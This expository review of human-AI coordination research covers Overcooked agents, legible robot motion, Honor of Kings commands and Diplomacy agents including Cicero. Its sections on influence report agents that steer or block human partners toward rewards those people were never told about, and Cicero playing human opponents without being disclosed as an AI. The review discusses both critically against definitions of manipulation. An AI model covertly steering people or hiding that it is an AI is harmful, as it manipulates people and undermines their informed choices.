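State blocking ranks first both in cross-play and with people, but the two methods with the lowest cross-play scores rank second and third with people. This may be partly because cross-play pairs each method's agents with each other, so a method also loses points when its agents make weak partners, whereas the human partners are the same for every method.

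Simulated partners with artificial preferences can also mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues compared four agents in Coordination Ring, first with simulated partners that had hidden preferences and then with 36 people. Their own agent, CooT, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It uses records of up to five previous games with its current partner to predict the best response. Another agent was trained only to imitate good responses to partners with hidden preferences. Each person played eight games in a row with each agent, so the trial with people measured learning about a partner as well as first meetings.

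| Agent | Average score with simulated partners | Average score with people | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation of good responses | 26.2 | 51.0 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 40.5 | 5 |

Hidden-utility self-play matched the best agents with simulated partners but came last with people, behind even the simple imitator. The simulated partners had learned from the same kind of private reward as its training partners, so the simulated test probably favored it. CooT's lead with people is less certain than it looks in the table, because the margins of error for the top two scores overlap.

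*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) describes a planned trial that would test the link directly. A person and an agent will control different engines of a simulated spacecraft as they try to land it together, and the researchers will check whether the agents that rank highest in cross-play also do best with people.

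## Whether a high Overcooked score shows cooperation

In many Overcooked kitchens, one cook can make and deliver soup alone. A high score may therefore come from working together, from cooking separately or from one player doing nearly everything.

### Counting useful hand-offs

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure how much the players rely on each other's actions. They describe each action by its preconditions, which are facts that must hold before a player can take it, and its effects, which are facts it makes true. An interdependence is an action *b* by one player and a later action *a* by the other, where

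effects(*b*) ⊆ preconditions(*a*).

For example, one player puts an onion on an empty counter, and only then can the other pick one up there.

An interdependence is constructive if the object passed from giver to receiver ends up in something the team delivers and is not passed in a circle. The giver must never get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

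Suppose Ana and Ben deliver one soup in Counter Circuit, the kitchen with a long counter in the middle. Here are three ways they could do it:

- Ana carries three onions to the pot, fetches a dish and delivers the soup while Ben wanders around. Nothing Ben does sets up any of Ana's actions, so the count is zero.
- Ben puts three onions on the middle counter, one after another. Ana picks each of them up, puts it in the pot and does the rest herself. The count is three.
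- Ben puts an onion on the counter, and Ana picks it up and puts it back. Ben then takes it to the pot and finishes the soup alone. There are two interdependences, but the onion has gone in a circle, so the constructive count is zero.

All three teams score 20 points.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, hidden-utility self-play and COLE, which concentrates its training on partners it cooperates with badly. They recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Participants played 16 rounds with AI partners in two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, players have to pass things to each other, while in Counter Circuit they can choose whether to. The table shows the average results. The last column for each kitchen is calculated from the other two, at 20 points per soup.

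| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependences | Per soup | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependences | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

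The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. We can learn little about the agents from the first correlation, because the layout all but forces them to work together. Each soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, so a team can hardly score without about four hand-offs per soup. In Counter Circuit, where players could choose whether to pass items, they averaged less than one hand-off per soup.

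The mismatch between score and cooperation is even clearer when the agents play with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and hidden-utility self-play both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive interdependences and hidden-utility self-play averaged 1.8.

In Counter Circuit, the agents also failed to take up most of the hand-offs that people started, from 70 per cent for COLE to 98 per cent for Fictitious Co-Play. These figures probably overstate how often the agents ignored an intended hand-off, because the measure counts any onion placed on a counter as the start of one, and people sometimes put things down just to free their hands.

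A scripted partner that kept passing onions gave a clearer test of cooperation. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive interdependences with it, compared with 4.4 if both players had followed the passing plan. Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-utility self-play never accepted an onion and delivered no soup, so in this case the score did reflect the failure to cooperate.

### When working separately is the right plan

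Players score by delivering soup, not by handing things to each other, so a low count of hand-offs isn't necessarily a fault. Two cooks who each fill their own pot and stay out of each other's way may be dividing the work sensibly. Teamwork researchers call this pooled interdependence, where each member contributes separately to a shared total, and Biswas and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their measure.

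This may help explain why participants rated their partners better than the counts would suggest. In the extended version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues report that average agreement in Counter Circuit with the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" was 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above the neutral 3. The researchers take this as a warning against relying on ratings, but participants may also have noticed helpful behaviour that the measure doesn't count, such as partners moving out of their way.

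Another of their experiments supports the defence of plain score. They retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence, and the agents produced more of it while scoring about the same. The researchers present this as a gain in cooperation with no loss of score. But the similar scores also mean that the extra hand-offs didn't get more soup delivered, at least with the partners used in training.

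This defence is weaker in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round. But passing fails if the partner doesn't join in, so an agent that knows nothing about its partner might reasonably carry its own onions. That choice is less reasonable once the partner has put several onions in front of the agent.

A fairer test would compare the team's score with the best score any agent could reach with the same partner, as Carroll and colleagues did with their reference agent in 2019. An agent that works alone has missed a chance to cooperate if its team scores well below that best score, but working alone was a good plan if the team comes close to it.

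### Who adapts to whom

A team may pass onions smoothly because the person has adapted to the agent, as people did when they gave way to Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents. A count of hand-offs doesn't show which player adapted to the other.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, trained an agent to play with partners who adapt to it. In their version of Overcooked, the team can make any of three salads, and each player must supply one ingredient of the same salad. They first trained simulated partners with players that always make a particular salad. These partners learned to wait, see which salad the other player was making, and help make it. The final agent trained with these partners and learned to choose first. It did so in 80 per cent of test games with new simulated partners, and when it led, the partner followed its choice 84 per cent of the time.

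Twenty-five people then played with the new agent and with PACE, the agent that tries to identify its partner's type. Teams delivered the salad in 80 per cent of games with the new agent and 52 per cent with PACE. People also rated the new agent 4.4 out of 7 for adaptiveness, compared with 2.6 for PACE. If the new agent led people as it had led the simulated partners, they rated it as more adaptive even though they were following it. The paper's main results don't show whether this happened, because they include delivery rates and ratings for the human games but not who chose first.

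CooT, the agent that uses records of earlier games with its partner, does at least part of the adapting itself. Wang and colleagues found nine comments from their 36 participants that described CooT as adapting, more than for any other agent they tested.

### Learning to influence a partner

An agent can also try to change what the person does. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this from recordings of people playing with each other. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings to estimate how valuable each action is, without any new games during training.

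The method can combine parts of different recorded games. In one recording, a player changes their mind and leaves a plate on the counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. Because serving earns points, the method assigns a high value to having a plate near the partner, and therefore to putting one there. The agent can learn this strategy even if nobody in the recordings used it on purpose.

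The researchers tested the agents with ten people on two tasks with altered rewards. A soup was worth double in the first task if the person delivered it, and in the second if it contained only tomatoes. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, nobody told the participants about either bonus. Teams with the new agent averaged 220 points on the first task, about 50 per cent more than with the next best method, and 165 on the second, about double what other teams scored. In one game, the agent left a plate beside its partner and went to fetch more ingredients. The partner then put down an onion and served the soup.

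A second agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. It blocked the person's way when they seemed to be heading for the onions and went back to its own work when they turned to the tomatoes. It scored roughly 50 per cent more than a version that looked only at the current situation.

Hong and colleagues checked whether this agent was simply better at cooking. They paired all the agents in this second experiment with a scripted player that always picked up onions and couldn't be influenced, and the agents scored about the same. The second agent's advantage with people therefore probably came from changing what those people did. The researchers also point out that teams scored much more in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because no team can deliver anything until it has filled a pot and cooked the first soup.

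### Team steering

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, build influence into training without using any human games. Their method has three stages.

First, they train five simulated teams and reward each agent for prompting its teammates to act. At each moment, the method picks out the action likely to change the shared situation most, such as picking up an object. One model predicts from the situation alone how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next four steps. A second model makes the same prediction but also knows what the agent has just done. The influence reward for that teammate is

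max(probability given the situation and the agent's action − probability given the situation alone, 0).

If putting down an onion raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent, the reward is 0.3. With several teammates, the agent gets the average reward.

Second, they train a model to watch the last 20 steps of play and estimate how closely the current team resembles each of the five. Let *p*(*m*) be the probability it gives to team *m*, and *S*(*m*) that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated quality of the current play is

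*Q* = the sum of *p*(*m*) × *S*(*m*) over the five teams.

Third, they train the final agent on the ordinary reward plus half of any rise in *Q* over the next ten steps. Suppose the play looks 70 per cent like a team that scores 0.3 and 30 per cent like one that scores 0.9, so *Q* is 0.48. If these percentages are reversed ten steps later, *Q* is 0.72 and the agent gets a bonus of 0.12.

This steering bonus depends on how the whole team plays. The agent can earn it by drawing its partners into a better pattern of play or by adapting to them, so despite the name "steering", the people may not change how they play.

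Thirty people took part in the trial. Ten each played with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent, as teams of three. Everyone played with the steering agent, MEP and GAMMA in three kitchens, and players could not talk. With one person, the steering agent was significantly better in the Pipeline kitchen, where onions must be passed along a chain to the pot. Teams averaged 251 points with it, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. With two people, it was significantly better in Forced Coordination, with 479 points compared with 435 and 423.

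The trial measured scores and opinions, not how people's play changed. One questionnaire item was about whether participants often had to change their actions to account for the AI, which is close to asking who adapts, but the paper reports only averages for fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance.

### A better plan or a hidden push

Influence can help people who lack information. A cook who doesn't know that tomato soup is worth double will waste time on onions, and a teammate that can't speak might help by leading them away from the onions. Hong and colleagues suggest that such agents could act as coaches. On this view, the shared reward justifies the influence, because the person gains from it too.

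But the person may not know why this is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. The bonus tasks nearly fit this definition because the participants could see the plate but didn't know the rule that made it matter. Their original choices were reasonable under the rules they had been given.

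*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that whether influence is hidden is an imperfect test of manipulation, because people can be fully aware of some forms of it. A player who can't reach the onions knows that the agent is in the way. Micah Carroll, who did not work on the study, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a video game but could be dangerous if an AI blocked access to other places or information. He noted that people can't yet easily tell an AI that it may argue for a strategy but not force it on them.

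A high Overcooked score does not show whether an AI teammate is cooperating, and neither does a good rating from the people who use it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 79 to 87 per cent of people found chat agents with hidden aims helpful in financial decisions, compared with 98 per cent for a neutral agent.

Researchers could pause the game and ask people what they think the agent wants them to do, then compare the answers with what they do next. *AI Watchdog* (2026) does something similar for chatbots, separately measuring whether people notice a manipulative message and whether they go along with it. Researchers could also explain the bonus afterwards and ask people whether they were happy to have been led that way. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Sheng and Paleja report doing either. The check with the scripted player shows that influence on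 people mattered, but not that people understood it.

The most informative test might be to give the agent a wrong goal, such as earning a bonus for onion soup that the game doesn't award. People who follow the agent because they understand its plan should stop when the plan lowers the team's score, provided they can see the score. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal could make people perform worse, but the agents in their trial always had the right one.

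## Actions and signals chosen to reveal a goal

An agent can make its plan easier to follow by choosing actions that reveal its goal early. Dragan and colleagues worked out how a robot could calculate the legibility of its own movements by predicting which goal an observer would infer after seeing only part of a movement.

### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa set out the model in full. The observer applies Bayes' rule, so a goal becomes more probable if a robot pursuing it would be likely to move as this one has. The observer also expects the robot to be efficient. A path with cost *C*, such as its length, has a probability proportional to e^(−*C*), so long detours are possible but unlikely. With some approximation, this gives

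P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now)),

where P(*G*) is how probable goal *G* seemed beforehand and V_G is the cost of the cheapest path to *G* from a given point. The difference in brackets is how much closer the robot has come to *G*. The cost of the path so far drops out because it is the same for every goal.

The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G*\*:

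legibility = Σ f(*t*) × P(*G*\* | path up to time *t*) / Σ f(*t*).

The weight f(*t*) can be the time remaining, so early moments count most. Predictability is e^(−*C*) for the whole path, so the path with the lowest *C* is the most predictable.

Suppose a robot is heading for room A, and an observer thinks rooms A and B are equally likely. Routes are scored by their number of steps, and fewer is better. The main hall leads towards both rooms for eight steps and then forks, with each room two steps beyond the fork. A side passage goes from the start to room A in 12 steps.

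| Steps taken | Probability of A, main hall | Probability of A, side passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% |
| 8 | 50% | 98% |
| 9 | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% (arrives) | 98% |

In the main hall, each of the first eight steps keeps the robot equally close to both rooms, so the observer learns nothing about its goal. After two steps in the side passage, the robot is 10 steps from A, as it was at the start, but 12 from B because it would have to turn back. The probability of A is then 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 per cent.

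The legibility scores are 0.51 for the main hall and 0.89 for the side passage. But an observer who already knew the robot was going to A would think the main hall about seven times as likely as the side passage, since e² is about 7.4. Taking the side passage adds two steps but makes the robot's goal fairly clear seven steps sooner.

A robot arm has no side passage to choose, so Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the legibility score. This produces the wide swing that makes a reaching hand legible, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

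### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Each had a predictable path and a more legible one. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct guesses scored higher. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random times. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant but small.

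Other participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable paths matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Five more people were asked how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot that assumes everyone expects the shortest path can therefore misjudge how people will read its movements.

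In some layouts, the formula also gives a higher legibility value the further the path bends, without limit, however strange the movement looks. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. They tested seven versions of the dot's path, from direct to very exaggerated, with 297 people. Scores rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off.

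In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with moderate exaggeration than with either extreme. With the most exaggerated path, they were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither object. The model can't predict this reaction because it divides all probability between the two listed goals.

These participants only watched videos. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested such movements in a physical task that people did with a robot. The results suggested that legible and predictable motion improved performance, made the work more fluent and increased people's trust and comfort.

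### Teams with a legible leader

Legibility also applies to the order of an agent's actions. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one first gathers all the pieces of the frame, the other can see that the drawers are free to work on.

Their agents use a Markov decision problem, a standard model in which an agent in state *x* takes action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. Each possible goal has its own reward function. For an agent pursuing goal *n*, the legible reward is

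r_leg(*x*, *a*) = P(goal *n* | *x*, *a*).

An agent heading for one apple might step left from a given position 80 per cent of the time, while an agent heading for another might step left 20 per cent of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, stepping left gives the first agent a reward of 0.8. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so an observer doesn't need to remember how the agent got there.

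In training, all the agents first learn to do the task as efficiently as possible. The follower's policy then stays fixed while the leader learns to maximise the legible reward instead. During the test, only the leader knows the order of the goals, and the follower has to infer each one from the leader's actions.

In the first game, two agents collected six food items that each took both agents to pick up. The researchers ran 250 games with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven. On the other two, they averaged 38 steps compared with 39, and 54 compared with 55. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next item up to one step sooner on the smaller grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest. The paper describes this difference as significant on the smallest grid, but it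 could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

In the second game, two hunters had to capture seven prey in a set order. On a 10-by-10 grid, teams with a legible leader took about 90 steps and ordinary teams about 113. On a 15-by-15 grid, the follower still identified the next prey sooner with a legible leader, but both kinds of team took about 135 steps. On a 20-by-20 grid, legibility made no clear difference to either measure. Faria and colleagues suggest that, on large grids, a leader that goes straight for its target gives the prey less time to cluster.

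No human took part in either game. The follower inferred goals by Bayes' rule, much like the observer assumed in the leader's training, and nothing distracted it from the leader's moves. The results show that legible actions can help an observer of this kind, but people may notice them more slowly or interpret them differently.

### Commands exchanged in Honor of Kings

An agent with a way to communicate can state its goal instead of showing it through actions. In the battle game Honor of Kings, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's crystal. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of command that people and agents shared in this game. Each command gives a place, something to do there and a time limit. One might tell a teammate to attack the dragon until it is dead.

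The system divides the map into 144 cells and sets the limit at 20 seconds, which is long enough for people to complete about 80 per cent of such plans. People send commands by dragging the game's signal buttons onto a small map, and they see the agents' commands as the same signals.

Three neural networks handle the exchange:

1. The first learns from recordings of expert players to propose where an agent should go and what it should do there.
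2. The second estimates how valuable each available command is, whether it came from a person or an agent, and chooses one.
3. The third carries out the chosen command. Its training rewards it for approaching the place as well as for playing well.

An agent that accepts a person's command goes to the requested place, but its own policy determines what it does there. Training the agents to complete nearly every command made them lose more games, because some commands were bad ideas or got the agent killed. The researchers settled on a version that completed 82 per cent.

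Thirty experienced players took part in the trial, half from the top 1 per cent of players and half from the top 30 per cent. They played with three types of agent without knowing which was which. One type did not communicate, one chose commands at random, and one chose them by estimated value. Agents could send commands only to people. The opponents were always five of the silent agents. The table gives the share of games won.

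| Team | Silent agents | Random choice | Choice by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Readable signals did not help when the agents chose badly. The random agents used the same commands as the best agents, but their teams won less often than teams with silent agents. People followed only 36 to 41 per cent of the random agents' commands, compared with 73 to 79 per cent of commands from the agents that chose by value, which was about as often as they followed other people's. They rated the agents that chose by value 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for the silent agents and 1.2 to 1.3 for the random ones.

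The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from people understanding the agents' plans, because people could also direct the agents. The agents used players' existing signals. All the participants had played for more than three years and already knew these signals, so the result is weak evidence about whether newcomers would understand the agents.

### A policy that people could read

A written policy could show what an agent would do in any situation, whereas a command reveals only one plan at a time. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents an Overcooked agent that follows a tree of if-then rules. A language model writes two sets of rules, one to predict the partner's next action and one to choose the agent's own. For instance, if the partner is holding an onion they just picked up, the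 agent predicts that they will put it in a pot.

The model then turns the rules into a program, tests it with a simulated partner and rewrites any rules that seem to cause problems. In one kitchen, the program at first fetched a dish whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. After the revision, it fetched the onions first. This and two other changes raised the average score from 160 to 187.

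Twenty volunteers played with the full agent and with two simpler versions, one that didn't predict the partner's behaviour and one that made no direct use of the prediction when choosing an action. The full agent had the highest average score in each of the five kitchens. The researchers recorded only scores, and they don't report that any volunteer saw the agent's rules or tried to predict its moves from them. The trial therefore shows that people could play well with the agent, but it doesn't show whether they could understand its policy.

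Rules like these seem more useful for checking the agent before or after a game than for working with it during one. A player would have to find the right branch while the soup was cooking, but could understand a legible movement or a signal on a map at a glance.

### When legible action is worth the cost

The side passage in the example adds two steps, so the team gains only if a partner uses the early information to save more than two. The detour is wasted if the partner would do the same thing whichever room the robot was going to. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found a similar trade-off on standard planning problems, where more legible plans were generally less efficient. Some kinds of problem also allowed much less improvement in legibility than others.

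Legibility also depends on which goals the observer has in mind. With three objects in a row, the most legible way to reach for the middle one is to go straight to it, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring object. If the observer is considering a goal that the agent hasn't accounted for, a movement meant to rule out other goals may suggest the wrong goal. Persiani and Hellström argue that the agent needs a model of how the observer thinks the agent works, which may differ from how it actually works. Agents that choose Hanabi hints by predicting the partner's response face the same difficulty.

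Finally, these signals work only if the partner sees them. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability (2025)* considers observers who can see only part of a maze. In one test, an agent has two routes to its goal, and the longer one passes through more squares that the observer can see. The longer route may therefore make the agent's goal clearer, but the observer would learn nothing from a detour out of sight. In Overcooked, a person busy with their own pot may miss a movement meant as a signal, even when the whole kitchen is in view.

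Conditions for such signals are better when a person is steering the robot and so has to watch it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a robot arm for people with motor impairments, who control it with a joystick while it infers which object they want. The arm moves in a way that shows its guess, so the user can let go of the joystick if the guess is right or correct it early if not. It takes more control only when its confidence is high. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the arm's guesses better and made less effort than with ordinary assistance. The arm chooses from a fixed list of objects, so it can't signal a correct guess when the user wants something else.

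## Fitting in with human players in Diplomacy

In Hanabi and Overcooked, all the players share one score, so a stranger can at least assume that a partner means to help. Players can't assume this in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 places. Each player starts with three or four centres and as many units, and anyone who gains 18 centres wins alone.

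On each turn, players first negotiate privately in pairs, and their promises aren't binding. Then everyone reveals written orders at the same time. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring place, carry an army across water, or support another unit's attack or defence. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place needs support, which can come from another player's unit. The support has to match the attack exactly. If England supports a German fleet's move into Sweden but the fleet sails for Denmark, the support is wasted.

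Players need allies to make progress, but since only one player can win outright, allies eventually have a reason to turn on each other. Experienced players often agree to a draw. Under one common system, the survivors share the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds, so players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average a seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent.

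### Self-play without talk

In the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, players can't talk and can signal only through their orders. For example, a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit that doesn't need help.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play, without any human games, to train an agent called DORA for this version. They first tried a two-player variant, France against Austria, in which the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA averaged 87 per cent of the points, or 78 per cent after the researchers adjusted for luck.

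The researchers then trained DORA for the seven-player game and tested one copy of it in games with six copies of another agent. In some games the other agent was SearchBot, which plans its moves using models trained on human games. In others it was an agent that learned by self-play like DORA, but started from a model of human play and kept using that model to suggest moves during training.

| Lone player | The other six players | Lone player's average score |
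|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Self-play from a human start | 2.2% |

The researchers attribute this to the game having several incompatible equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If two players would both gain by attacking a third, they have to coordinate on where to attack, who attacks and who supports. Any arrangement is stable once both players expect it, but a newcomer who expects a different one will support attacks that never come. This problem doesn't arise in the two-player game, where the players' interests are opposed.

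DORA's 11.0 per cent is only a little below an equal share, and SearchBot is a stand-in for people. The two DORA runs provide better evidence. They used the same method and neither agent should be much stronger than the other, yet each did badly when it played alone among copies of the other. The agent that started from human play did far better than DORA among SearchBots, which suggests that this start led it to an equilibrium more compatible with how people play.

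### A penalty for departing from human play

In Overcooked, researchers had already trained agents with a model that imitates people. Imitation is less reliable in Diplomacy, where such models play worse than the people they copy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore used the imitation model as an anchor. They assumed that each player looks for the policy π with the highest value of

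*U*(π) = expected score of π − λ × *D*(π, τ),

where τ is the imitation model's policy and *D* measures how far π departs from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) over all actions *a*. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of action *a*, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

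τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose a player can attack in the north or the south, and people in this position attack in the north 90 per cent of the time. The northern attack has an expected score of 0.20 and the southern attack 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the northern attack gets a weight of 0.9 × e² = 6.65 and the southern attack gets 0.1 × e^2.5 = 1.22, so the player attacks in the south 15 per cent of the time (1.22/7.87).

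| λ | Probability of attacking in the north | Probability of attacking in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With λ = 0.1, always going south would earn 0.25 minus a penalty of 0.23, leaving 0.02. Copying people exactly would earn 0.205, and the 15 per cent mixture would earn slightly more, at 0.206 after its penalty.

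In a real game, the expected scores depend on what everyone else does. A southern attack that needs an ally's support is worth little if human allies rarely send support there. The program therefore applies the rule to all seven players repeatedly, updating the expected scores each time to reflect the others' latest choices. Each time, it also draws a new λ for each player, from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns, because some people play more conventionally than others.

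The agent, Diplodocus, then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001 on every turn but the first, so the penalty hardly restricts it. It fits in mainly because it predicts that the other players will act like people, and because it learned the value of each position from games between players who stayed close to human play.

### Diplodocus among people

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. They also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent that had learned the best response to the imitation model. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was an agent, but not which one. Hourly pay gave them less reason to collude. The ranking covers the 43 people and agents that played at least five games, and it adjusts for their opponents' strength and the powers they played.

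| Agent | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

DORA had beaten top players in the two-player game, but in this tournament it scored slightly less than an equal share. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

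Three expert players reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each chose a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with. But one called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", while another called it "very weak". One expert thought Diplodocus-High's willingness to cooperate was low, while another thought it was very strong in at least some games.

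The experts' comments also show how signalling through moves alone can fail. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, which one expert said was equivalent to signalling nothing. The offers looked even less sincere because BRBot still attacked when it had the chance. The same expert thought DORA failed to account for people's vindictiveness. In one game, it kept acting as if Russia would not attack, apparently because attacking wasn't Russia's best move. Diplodocus-Low made clearer offers, but seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before a partner could benefit from them.

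### How Cicero planned and wrote messages

When players can talk, an agent trained from scratch by self-play has little chance of learning to negotiate in English. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, an agent from Meta that combines a language model with the planning method used for Diplodocus. They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in all. Cicero works as follows:

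1. **Predict everyone's moves.** A model trained on human games estimates what each player will do, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. The planner then shifts the estimate towards actions that would benefit the player.
2. **Choose its own orders.** Cicero looks for the best response to these predictions, with a small penalty for orders that don't fit what it and the others have been saying.
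3. **Choose an intent.** An intent is a set of planned actions for Cicero and the person it is writing to. For the current turn, Cicero's part is the orders it now plans to give. The other part is whichever of the recipient's likely actions would help Cicero most.
4. **Write a message.** The language model writes a message that fits the intent, the board and the conversation so far.
5. **Filter the message.** Other programs reject messages that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or would put Cicero at a disadvantage.

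Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest plan.

To learn the fourth step, the language model needed examples of human messages labelled with the writer's intent. The orders players eventually gave were not reliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict orders from conversations, using only cases where players seemed to have told the truth about their orders. They used its predictions as the labels.

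In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that it will withdraw, and moves its own fleet away. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero expects an attack and strikes first. If England agrees but asks Cicero to abandon two valuable positions in return, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are. Cicero judges a promise by what people usually do after such a conversation and by whether the other player would gain by breaking it, without a separate system for detecting lies.

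Experts examined unfiltered messages written for 126 situations. They found 93 per cent consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that knew neither the plan nor the board. In tests, the filters detected 83 per cent of nonsensical messages and 65 per cent of those that contradicted the intent.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

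The researchers did not tell the opponents that they were playing with an AI until after the study. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but no messages during games suggested that anyone had noticed. The researchers thought time pressure might have helped the AI go unnoticed, because people in a hurry make mistakes similar to the AI's.

### Comparing promises with orders

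The league results show that Cicero could win against human players, but not how much its messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in two ways.

First, they ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. The three sent either ordinary English messages, only the parts of them about moves and alliances, or random messages from old games. The kind of message made no significant difference. The best kind gained about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's tactics therefore seem to have mattered much more than its messages, although messages might matter more with people than with copies.

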